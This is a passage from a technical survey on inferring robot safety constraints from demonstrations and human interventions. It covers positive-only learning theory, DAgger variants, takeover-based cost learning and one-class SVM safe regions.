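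Lee and colleagues say only that the states outside the support *may* not be safe. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) go further in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a test suite for algorithms that infer constraints from demonstrations. They argue that if none of the expert agents visited some places, it is reasonable to infer that those places must be unsafe. This is fair in their simulations, where most of the robots earn reward for the distance they cover, and a pendulum earns more on its left side, where the forbidden region is. An expert that stays out of such a region gives up reward, so $q$ is small. The same inference would be a mistake for the far corner in the Pusher task, because the supervisor has no reason to go there.

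### Learning from positive examples alone

The problem arose in language learning before it arose in robotics. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from its sentences alone, without seeing any string marked as ungrammatical. In his setting, the learner receives a stream of members of an unknown set, and the stream eventually includes every member. After each one, the learner guesses what the set is. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

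Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every set in a collection that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set. In the proof, a teacher repeatedly shows the learner one member of the infinite set until it guesses the set containing only that member, then adds a second member until it guesses the pair, and so on. A learner that succeeds on all the finite sets will keep changing its guess forever on this stream, so it fails on the infinite set.

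Many writers have used the theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what exactly it shows. The theorem still allows learning from positive examples in some cases. If the collection contains only finite sets, a learner that always guesses exactly what it has seen so far will end up right. A learner can also succeed on any finite list of candidates, such as all the possible safe regions on a small grid. The difficulty for a robot is that Gold's stream eventually includes every member of the set, while a supervisor's recordings eventually include only the states in the support. Given endless demonstrations, the learner that guesses what it has seen would converge on the support and not on $K$.

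B. K. Natarajan began a second line of work in 1987, in which the learner has a limited number of random examples and may make small errors. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) studies a version close to what a robot needs. The learner sees only positive examples and must output a subset of the true set. If the true set is $K$, such a learner never declares a forbidden state safe. Natarajan proved that this is feasible if and only if the class of candidate sets is small enough that the logarithm of their number grows only polynomially with the length of a state's description, and is closed under intersection, meaning that whenever two candidates overlap, their overlap is also a candidate.

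To see why the second condition is necessary, suppose $f$ and $g$ are candidates but their overlap is not, and suppose all the examples come from the overlap. The true set could be $f$ or $g$, so the output has to lie inside both. To be accurate, it also has to cover the overlap. Only the overlap meets both requirements, but the learner is not allowed to output it because it is not a candidate.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the table's edges meet the condition. If the safe region is such a rectangle, the learner outputs the smallest one that contains all the visited states. A wall whose direction is known also meets it, because the learner only has to find the wall's position and can put it at the nearest visited state. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists linear subspaces among other natural classes closed under intersection.

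Even a flat wall, the simplest virtual fixture, cannot be learned from safe demonstrations alone if its angle is unknown. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts Natarajan's result that half-spaces in two dimensions, the regions on one side of a straight line, are not learnable from positive examples. Imagine a thousand states spaced evenly round a circle. A straight wall can cut off any one of them and leave the other 999 on the safe side. Fifty examples reveal at most fifty of the states. The wall might miss the circle, and all the states might be safe and equally common. Or it might cut off one unseen state that makes up half of the cases on which the learner will be judged. The examples look almost the same either way. A learner that calls the unseen states forbidden fails in the first case, and one that calls them safe is likely to fail in the second. The same argument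 applies to a larger sample if the circle has more states, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

One might let the learner output a region outside the candidate class. Learning is then possible if and only if the finite intersections of the candidates have finite *VC dimension*, a known condition set out in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026). The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can divide in every possible way. When learning is possible, the learner can simply output the *closure* of the sample, the set of all points that belong to every candidate consistent with it. For half-spaces, the closure is the convex hull of the visited states, the shape a rubber band would take around them. If the visited states all lie on the safe side of a flat wall, so does everything inside the hull. But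 intersections of half-spaces in the plane include polygons with any number of corners, so their VC dimension is infinite, and no fixed number of examples makes the hull a good approximation in every case.

Safe demonstrations reveal even less about obstacles inside the workspace. Suppose an engineer knows that the forbidden region is one rectangle somewhere on the table. However dense the recordings are, a small enough rectangle fits between the visited states, so any unvisited state could lie inside it. The closure then contains only the visited states. If the engineer also knows that the rectangle is at least 10 centimetres on each side, then any gap in the recordings too small to hold it is safe.

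These results apply when a learner must succeed under every distribution of states, which is a demanding requirement. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), Ben-David and colleagues show that learning remains impossible even when positive examples are guaranteed a minimum share of the distribution. But they also report methods that learn every class of finite VC dimension if the distribution meets a mild smoothness condition. Such conditions limit how much probability can concentrate on a few unseen states, as it did in the circle example.

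Natarajan conjectured that his condition would still be necessary if the learner were allowed errors in both directions. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with a learner that adds one random outside element to the closure, choosing from so long a list that it rarely picks any particular one. This keeps the expected error small, but a random choice is a poor reason for a robot to treat an unvisited state as safe. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether learners that use no randomness can learn certain classes. The result depends on very large infinite domains and does not affect any state that a digital computer can store.

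The theory also assumes that the positive examples come from the same distribution later used to measure error. This doesn't hold for a robot, whose own mistakes take it to states that the supervisor visited rarely or never. If the candidate class is right, the closure still lies inside $K$, so the robot is safe in any state within the closure. But the closure is no longer guaranteed to cover most of the safe states the robot will encounter.

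### A grid with twenty-five cells

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an example on a five-by-five grid. A supervisor can move in any of eight directions and takes the shortest safe path from a start to a goal. The forbidden cells form a U. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or forbidden, so there are initially $2^{25}$ candidate regions, about 33.6 million.

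A safe demonstration shows that the cells on its path are safe, and each newly visited cell halves the number of candidate forbidden regions. Chou and colleagues also use the shorter paths that the supervisor did not take as evidence. They assume that the supervisor minimises path length, so any shorter path between the same start and goal must pass through at least one forbidden cell. The count of visited cells in this table follows from their figures.

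| Demonstrations | Cells visited | Candidates left by safe paths | Candidates left when shorter untaken paths also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. The safe paths give no information about these cells, so all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of safe and forbidden cells remain possible, including the one in which the whole grid is safe. The shorter paths reduce these to three, and the same six cells are forbidden in all three.

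At least one of the last two cells, $a$ and $b$, is forbidden, because a shorter path through both exists and the supervisor did not take it. To find out which, we would need a start and a goal for which some path is shorter than the supervisor's and passes through only one of the two cells. Chou and colleagues report that no such task exists on this grid. So $a$ alone, $b$ alone or both could be forbidden, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not rule out any of these possibilities.

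When the cost function is path length, a supervisor who drives straight along the edge of an obstacle provides no evidence about the cells next to the path, because a straight path cannot be shortened. Chou and colleagues also prove that, in general, this kind of evidence can establish danger only within one step of the forbidden region's edge.

Only a visit can prove that a cell is safe, because a shorter untaken path shows only that some cell on it is forbidden. The demonstrations can therefore never rule out the candidate in which every unvisited cell is forbidden, so it is one of the final three.

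### Forbidden or merely expensive

The shorter paths count as evidence because Chou and colleagues know what the supervisor was minimising. Without that knowledge, a detour has at least two explanations. Suppose a robot goes three metres out of its way to avoid a rug. The rug may be forbidden, or the supervisor may dislike crossing it as much as driving an extra five metres. Both explanations predict the same path. They predict different paths only when the detour is longer than five metres, because a supervisor who merely dislikes the rug would then drive across it.

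Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how general this is for constrained Markov decision processes. They assume that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, and that the objective includes a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique. The best policy for a reward $R$ with a limit on a cost $C$ is then also the best policy without any limit for the reward

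$$R - \xi C, \qquad \xi \ge 0,$$

for some fixed price $\xi$. So an observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell a limit from a price. The difference matters once the robot's surroundings change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is certain to carry over to new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant.

According to Liu and colleagues, algorithms usually deal with this by assuming that the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Many score the candidate sets by maximum likelihood. Preferring the smallest set means presuming that an unvisited state is safe unless forbidding it helps explain the demonstrations. On the five by five grid, this preference would rule out the candidate with both $a$ and $b$ forbidden, but it would leave open which of the two is forbidden.

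### What more demonstrations buy

More recordings do narrow down one quantity, the supervisor's own chance of entering a region. Choose a region before looking at the data, and let $p$ be the probability that a demonstration enters it. If the $n$ demonstrations are independent, the chance that none of them enters is $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 0.05, which leaves

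$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

The bound is about 6% for 50 demonstrations and 2.5% for the 120 demonstrations of a Pusher trial. To lower it to 0.1%, the supervisor would have to record about 3,000. Natarajan also raises one minus a small probability to a power to calculate how many examples a learner needs.

The number $n$ counts demonstrations, not recorded states. Fifty runs of 200 steps produce 10,000 states, but neighbouring states in a run are nearly identical, so it would be wrong to divide 3 by 10,000. The region also has to be chosen in advance. Someone who divides the table into 1,000 regions and wants a bound that holds for all of them at once has to split the 0.05 among them. This raises the bound to about $\ln(20{,}000)/n$, or $9.9/n$, which is about 20% for 50 demonstrations.

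Even a very small $p$ limits only the chance that the supervisor $\pi^*$ strays, not the chance that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ does. In the surgical experiment from the first section, more than 50 demonstrations never left the red line, so the supervisor's chance of straying under those conditions was at most about 6%. On a platform that was now moving, the policy cloned from those demonstrations left the line in 76% of its runs.

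The bound is also the same for harmless and dangerous regions. If no demonstration enters the far corner of the table or a red region, the bound is $3/n$ for both. With unlimited demonstrations, we would know that both probabilities are zero and know the support exactly, but every safe region that contains the support would still fit the demonstrations.

### Ways to break the tie

The recordings do not determine which candidate is correct, so choosing one requires an added assumption or another kind of data. An assumption is easier to add, but someone has to justify it for the task at hand. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) notes that many sets of constraints describe the same expert trajectories. It chooses constraints that stay close to the data by fitting a decision tree around the demonstrated states and treating what falls inside as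 safe. Chou and colleagues let the user state a preference among candidates, such as for a forbidden region in one piece. This gives a single answer and improved their results, but they point out that the cells it marks as unsafe are no longer guaranteed to be unsafe.

Demonstrations of other tasks can help identify the forbidden region without assumptions about its shape. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) warns that constraint learning typically forbids everything the supervisor did not do. Its remedy is to learn constraints that hold across tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each new task gives the supervisor a reason to visit new states, which shows that more states are safe and strengthens the evidence that the states still unvisited are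 forbidden.

A learner could also ask whether a chosen point belongs to the set. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) shows that a learner allowed to do this can learn classes that cannot be learned from positive examples alone. This is unusual, since such questions mostly just make learning faster. For a robot, a person would have to answer the questions, and would have to recognise danger in a state that nobody has yet been in.

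| Added assumption or data | How it breaks the tie | Price |
|---|---|---|
| States unlike the recorded ones count as forbidden | Selects a candidate close to the visited states | The robot avoids many harmless states, and the boundary depends on a chosen measure of similarity |
| The safe region has a known shape | Leaves only a few numbers to estimate | If the shape is wrong, forbidden states can appear to be guaranteed safe |
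| The supervisor minimises a known cost | Turns cheaper untaken paths into evidence of danger | Requires the cost and the dynamics; a detour for any other reason produces a false forbidden region |
| The smallest set of constraints is the right one | Treats a state as safe unless forbidding it explains something | Misses dangers that the supervisor had no incentive to approach |
| Demonstrations of many tasks | Prove more states safe and give absence more weight | More recording; states that no task requires stay undetermined |
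| Answers to "is this state safe?" | Settle chosen states directly | A person's time, and the ability to judge states nobody has visited |
| A written constraint | Defines the region outright | Someone must be able to write it, and the robot must be able to measure it |
| Corrections while the robot acts | Show what to do in states the robot reaches by its own errors | A partly trained robot has to run under supervision, possibly near the danger |
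| Examples of failure or near-failure | Label some unvisited states as dangerous | Someone has to cause, simulate or find them, and kinds of failure without an example stay undetermined |

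## Corrections while the robot acts, 2011 to 2026

A cloned policy fails in states that the supervisor never visited. One remedy, from 2011, is to let the robot reach those states and have the supervisor show it what to do there. These corrections teach the robot how to return after it drifts from the demonstrated states. Later researchers also used corrections as evidence about the forbidden region, since people usually interrupt a robot for a reason.

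### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues called their algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Record demonstrations and clone a first policy from them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Have the supervisor label each of these states with the control $\pi^*(x)$ that she would have used there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole set.
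5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, Pomerleau's van might end up a metre left of centre, and step 3 would pair the camera image from there with a right turn. In the simplest version, the label is only added to the data, and the robot continues under its own control. The supervisor's control can also replace the robot's with probability $\beta_i$ in round $i$, where $\beta_i$ falls towards zero as the policy improves.

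Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for about a thousand images per round. More laps of ordinary demonstration did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The supervisor, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the supervisor labeled those situations with the action to take, and later policies learned to jump.

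### Where the two error bounds come from

The theory allows any cost between 0 and 1 per step. To measure safety, we can set the cost to 1 when the robot is in $K^C$ and 0 otherwise. The total cost $J(\pi)$ is then the expected number of steps that policy $\pi$ spends in the forbidden region during a run of $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^*) = 0$ for a safe supervisor.

Suppose the cloned policy chooses a different control from the supervisor's with average probability $\varepsilon$, measured on the supervisor's states. Then

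$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of a first error, which is at most $T\varepsilon$ over the run. The other comes from covariate shift, which can make the robot incur the full cost on every remaining step after that error. In some problems, the cost does grow quadratically in $T$.

Now suppose that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the robot's own states. The expected number of errors in a run is then $T\varepsilon$, wherever the robot goes. Let $M$ be the most that one wrong control can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards. This gives

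$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + M\,T\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the cloning bound allows 40 forbidden steps per run. If the supervisor can always recover quickly enough that $M = 5$, the second bound allows only one.

DAgger's guarantee has the second form, plus a remainder that shrinks over the rounds. Its $\varepsilon$ is the loss of the best single policy on the states from all rounds combined, which may be harder to keep small than the loss on a supervisor's tidy demonstrations. The guarantee also requires a *no-regret* training method, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Standard results ensure this for strongly convex losses, but a deep network's training loss is generally not strongly convex. Gao and colleagues add that the bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

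If one wrong control takes the robot into the backward reachable tube and it ends up stuck in the forbidden region, $M$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. This problem did not appear in the racing game because the software put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall.

### The robot has to make its mistakes first

The robot has to enter a bad state before a supervisor can label what it should do there. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) measured how badly DAgger's partly trained policies performed while collecting data. On a simulated humanoid that had to walk without falling, those policies received over 80% less reward than the supervisor. On a physical robot, some of that loss would come from real falls.

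A larger $\beta_i$ makes the early rounds safer, but it also keeps the robot closer to the supervisor's states. If $\beta_i = 1$ in every round, the method is behaviour cloning. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that human supervisors steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. If turning the wheel has no effect, or only an intermittent one, they may overcorrect, which makes the labels worse.

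The labels also do not help determine the forbidden region. A label records the control the supervisor would apply in a state, but not whether that state is harmless, dangerous or already a violation.

### Rules for handing over control

The methods that followed DAgger let the supervisor take control when the robot is likely to need help. They differ mainly in the rule for when control switches.

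Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict, without asking the supervisor, whether

$$\|\hat\pi(x) - \pi^*(x)\|^2 > \tau.$$

SafeDAgger predicts when the policy's action will differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold $\tau$. The supervisor drives in those states, and only they are added to the training set. In a racing simulator with a program as supervisor, the chosen $\tau$ flagged about a fifth of the initial data. When the supervisor could take over, even the policy trained only by behavior cloning drove the test tracks perfectly, with the supervisor in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the policy drove perfectly without the supervisor.

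This rule measures disagreement, which is not always dangerous. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a large difference in control may be harmless while a gripper moves through free space, but not while it is closing on an object. The cloning loss also fails to distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones.

SHIV, another method from 2016, decides whether to request a label based on the support of the recorded states. It fits a boundary around those states with a one-class support vector machine, which needs only positive examples, and measures how far a new state is from the boundary. SHIV therefore requests a label for an unfamiliar state even if that state is harmless.

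In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger by Kelly and colleagues, a person watches the robot and takes over when she judges that it has left the *permitted set* $P$. She keeps control until the robot is back in $P$, and the algorithm records labels only during that time. At each takeover it also records the policy's *doubt*, which is how much the outputs of several separately trained networks disagree. The algorithm uses the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold, and it estimates $P$ as the set of states where doubt is below that threshold.

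Kelly and colleagues tested the estimate in a simulation where a car weaves between parked cars on a two-lane road. The trained policy collided about once every 1.6 kilometres when it started inside the estimated set, and once every 130 metres when it started from similar states outside it. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. That test covered only about a kilometre per policy, and they treat it only as a reason for further trials. They state that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise and react to danger quickly.

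Constant watching is tiring, and it becomes impractical with several robots. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the robot request help under either of two conditions:

$$\text{novelty}(x) > \delta \quad \text{or} \quad \text{risk}(x) > \eta$$

Novelty is again the disagreement among several networks. Risk is one minus an estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task from $x$. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the algorithm places each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. The robot takes control back only when its action is close to the supervisor's and its risk is below a stricter limit, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

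Hoque and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. All the policies started from 30 demonstrations, and the cloned policy received extra data to make up for having no takeovers. The last column averages over successful training episodes.

| Training method | Successes without help, of 100 | Supervisor's controls per episode |
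|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 19.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty rule only | 49 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk rule only | 49 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both rules | 73 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor less often than HG-DAgger, but each interruption lasted longer. On a physical da Vinci robot routing a cable around four pegs, the cloned policy succeeded in none of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10 and ThriftyDAgger in 12. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though participants also played a memory game under ThriftyDAgger and had no second task under HG-DAgger.

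None of this measures safety directly. ThriftyDAgger's risk is the chance that the robot won't finish its task, so it is high when a ring is wedged harmlessly against the cylinder and low when a robot reliably finishes by brushing past a person.

### Disturbing the supervisor

Laskey and colleagues' method, DART, collects demonstrations of recovery without running a half-trained policy. It adds random noise to the supervisor's controls while she demonstrates. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the recordings show her steering it back.

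The noise should resemble the errors that the learned policy will make. DART trains a provisional policy and compares its controls with the supervisor's on recorded states. It then draws Gaussian noise with covariance

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t)\big)^\top,$$

scaled up if the final policy is likely to err more than this. If the provisional policy mostly errs sideways, the supervisor mostly gets pushed sideways.

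On the simulated humanoid, DART matched DAgger's final performance but reduced the supervisor's reward during collection by only 5%. Four people also taught a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard, each giving 40 demonstrations per method. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with plain behavior cloning. With twice the noise variance, DART's success rate was 72%, perhaps because the disturbance was too large for the supervisors to handle.

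DART widens the support by weakening the assumption that demonstrations are safe. Its Gaussian noise gives every control some probability, so a tool a centimetre from a red region may enter it before the supervisor can react, and the algorithm would record those states as safe. If the noise is small enough to prevent this in practice, the recordings may lack recoveries from the larger errors that matter most.

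### What a takeover adds to the evidence

The probability of a set of safe demonstrations does not depend on $K$ once the supervisor's policy is fixed. Takeovers are different. Let $b_t = 1$ if the supervisor takes over at step $t$ and $b_t = 0$ if she leaves the robot in control. If she takes over exactly when the robot leaves $P$, then

$$p(b_t \mid x_t, P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b_t = \mathbf{1}[x_t \notin P],\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

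Here the unknown set $P$ is on the right-hand side, so the recordings can rule out candidates that omit permitted states as well as candidates that include forbidden ones. $P$ must contain every state in which she let the robot continue, including states she would never have visited herself, and exclude every state in which she took over.

Spencer and colleagues built a learning method on this idea in 2020. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) explains that the method learns a cost that is high for states shortly before a takeover and low for states without one. The policy then minimises this cost together with the usual copying loss. The moment of a takeover shows what the supervisor would not accept, even if she then steers badly, whereas a demonstration shows only what she does.

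However, $P$ differs from $K$ because a careful supervisor takes over before the robot enters the backward reachable tube. The takeover then marks her own safety margin, which depends on her reactions and her trust in the robot. Treating everything outside $P$ as forbidden would make the robot somewhat too cautious, which is usually tolerable. The inference has worse problems when people do not follow the rule.

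### When people take over, and why

People are inconsistent about when they intervene. *GAINS* (2026) had two operators watch the same videos of robot failures several times. For each operator, the timing of more than half of the interventions differed between viewings by over a third of a second (10 frames at 30 frames per second). At 2 m/s, the braking robot from the second section moves 67 centimetres in a third of a second, which is more than the 50 centimetres it needs to stop.

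Corrections also come late. When Zhu and colleagues had people supervise simulated cars, some supervisors never reacted, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over when a crash was already unavoidable. When a takeover is late, the dangerous states further back wrongly count as accepted, and harmless states close to the takeover may wrongly count as bad.

To allow for this, Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that she could not prevent. They treat this rating $\alpha$ as the amount of accumulated cost that she was tolerating. If segment $i$ of a drive ended in a takeover, segment $j$ did not, and $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$, then

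$$\text{cost}(i) > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge \text{cost}(j).$$

A network learns a cost for each state and control from many such comparisons. Its training also includes a term based on noisy copies of the supervisor's controls. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road.

| Learning method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
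|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, the method that treats the timing of takeovers as accurate did worse than ignoring the timing. It learned to rate states as good when the supervisor was merely slow to take over, and its cars drove fastest and always crashed. Besides using delay ratings, the new method had the advantage of learning from unsupervised drives, including those that ended in crashes. Without those drives, its highway figure was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones, so delay also harms a method that uses only the corrections.

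A takeover may not concern danger at all. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks, about 200,000 time steps in total. If people reacted to bad controls, the robot's controls just before a takeover should have been worse than at other times. They were almost equally good. What came before a takeover was a stretch without progress. Writing $V(x)$ for the estimated value of a state, which is high when success is near, the researchers found that takeovers were likely when

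$$V(x_t) - V(x_{t-k}) < \delta,$$

that is, when the last $k$ steps had gained little or lost ground. Simulated supervisors that followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as the real participants did. Nothing can break in a simulator, so the study cannot tell us how often people interrupt a real robot out of impatience. But it does show that a method which forbids the states before every takeover may end up forbidding places where the robot was only slow.

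The participants' corrections were not especially good either, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion. Their method, Q-OIL, is reinforcement learning with a reward for finishing the task and a small bonus for each step in which a person is in control. An ordinary learner would pass part of the bonus back to earlier steps, so the robot would learn to get into trouble to earn it. Q-OIL prevents this by estimating the value of later states without the bonus. It raised success rates by 10 to 50% over competing methods in simulation and on real robots, but it no longer infers which states to avoid.

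Other recent work on physical robots also uses corrections selectively. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) keeps the policy close to the human's controls in states where those controls are consistent, and lets it explore where they vary. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) treats corrections as valuable mainly because they show what the robot should have done in states where it was about to fail.

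Even perfectly timed takeovers would not specify the task. In an example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a craft that has to land can avoid interventions by landing well or by never going near the ground. Takeovers also provide less evidence about danger as the robot improves. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned in their last round of training because the policy needed so little help. A robot that no longer triggers takeovers may have learned where the forbidden region is, or it may have learned a narrow set of behaviors that never bring it close.

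## Treating the demonstrated region as the safe region, 2018

Corrections take up a person's time while a half-trained robot is running. Lee and colleagues, who added the red regions to the Pusher task, tried to keep the robot safe using only the demonstrations, without a reward, a written constraint or a model of how controls change the state. Their method treats the states the supervisor visited as safe and every other state as suspect. A learned function measures how far inside the visited region the robot is, and a second controller takes over near the edge. SHIV had used the same kind of boundary to decide when to ask a person for a label, but this method has no person to ask.

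### The smallest region that holds the data

Let $P(B)$ be the probability that a state visited by the supervisor lies in the region $B$, and let $\mu(B)$ be the volume of $B$. The *minimum-volume set* is the smallest region that captures a chosen share $\alpha$ of the probability:

$$B(\alpha) = \arg\min_{B}\,\{\mu(B) : P(B) \ge \alpha\}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the support. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the set may leave out 5% of the probability, and it drops the least visited states first because they take up the most volume for their probability. On the Pusher table, the corridors would get narrower and a rarely used branch might disappear. Estimators usually use an $\alpha$ below 1 so that a few odd recordings do not stretch the region.

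Nobody can compute this set exactly, because $P$ is unknown. Applied literally to a finite sample, the definition would return only the recorded points, since isolated points have no volume. Any usable estimator therefore adds an assumption about how far safety extends around a recorded state.

### The one-class support vector machine

Like SHIV, Lee and colleagues use a *one-class support vector machine*. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, describe how it works. A function $\phi$ maps each of the $m$ recorded states into another space, and the algorithm looks for the plane that separates the mapped points from the origin by the widest margin:

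$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top\phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The number $\xi_i$ measures how far state $i$ falls on the wrong side, and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how many states may do so. At most a share $\nu$ of the recorded states ends up outside the region. With the Gaussian kernel that Lee and colleagues chose, the result is a *decision function*

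$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x - x_i\|^2} - \rho, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

Each recorded state contributes a bump of height $a_i$, and $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. Many of the weights $a_i$ are usually zero, and the states with positive weights are the *support vectors*. The estimated region is the set where $g(x) \ge 0$. Well inside this region, several bumps overlap and $g$ is large. Far away, every bump is close to zero, so $g$ is close to $-\rho$.

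Many different regions contain the required share of the data. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that the answer is unique only because the algorithm selects a region that is small in the mapped space, so what counts as small depends on the kernel. They left the choice of kernel width open. In one of their toy examples, the algorithm practically ignored a few points in a corner until the kernel width was reduced from 0.5 to 0.1.

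They also prove a bound on the probability that a new point from the same source falls outside the region by a certain margin. For a robot, this limits how often the method raises a false alarm about the supervisor's own behaviour, but not how much of the forbidden region lies inside the boundary, which is the error that causes collisions.

The method was designed to detect novelty. When Schölkopf and colleagues ran it on images of handwritten digits, most of the twenty images it ranked as strangest were atypical or mislabelled. A state outside the boundary is unusual in the same sense, but calling it dangerous requires a further assumption.

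### One estimator for each time step

Lee and colleagues use two separate regions, $B_0$ and $B_1$, to show a problem with pooling all the recorded states. Every demonstration starts in $B_0$, moves to $B_1$ after one step and stays there. If each demonstration contains 100 states, $B_0$ holds 1% of the data. An estimator that may leave out 5% of the data can reduce the volume of its estimated region by dropping $B_0$. The robot would then start every run in a state classified as unsafe, although the supervisor passed through $B_0$ in every demonstration.

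Something similar happens whenever a supervisor finishes early and waits. Most of the data then comes from waiting, and only a small share comes from the states that the robot must pass through on the way. If the constraints change over time, pooling can also cause the opposite error, because a region that is safe only late in the task may be treated as safe at the beginning.

The remedy is to train a separate estimator $g_t$ for each time step $t$, using only the states recorded at that step. Every demonstration passes through $B_0$ at step 0, so $g_0$ includes $B_0$. But with 120 demonstrations of 100 states each, every estimator has only 120 training examples, whereas a pooled one would have 12,000. The demonstrations should also keep roughly the same pace. If one reaches the goal at step 60 and another at step 90, the estimators for the steps in between have to cover both a finished task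 and an unfinished one.

### Switching and recovery

At each step, the robot computes the control $\hat u_t = \hat\pi(x_t)$ that its cloned policy proposes, and compares the length of that control with the current value of $g_t$:

$$\text{apply } \hat u_t \text{ if } g_t(x_t) > \lambda\|\hat u_t\|, \quad \text{otherwise recover}$$

Multiplying the size of a control by $\lambda$ gives the largest drop in $g_t$ that the control might cause. If $\lambda = 2$ and $g_t(x_t) = 0.3$, the robot may apply a control of length 0.1 but not one of length 0.2. The robot may apply only small controls near the edge.

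A control barrier function also slows the robot near an edge, but it uses a model to predict where a control will take the robot. The switching rule has no model, so it has to ignore direction. It rejects a long control whether that control would take the robot out of the region or straight back to the middle.

The simplest recovery would be to stop for the rest of the run. *Derivative-free recovery* tries to climb $g_t$ instead. Ordinary optimisation methods would test several nearby states and move to the best, but a robot can evaluate $g_t$ at a state only by recording it there, and every test moves the robot. The loop therefore uses one test at a time:

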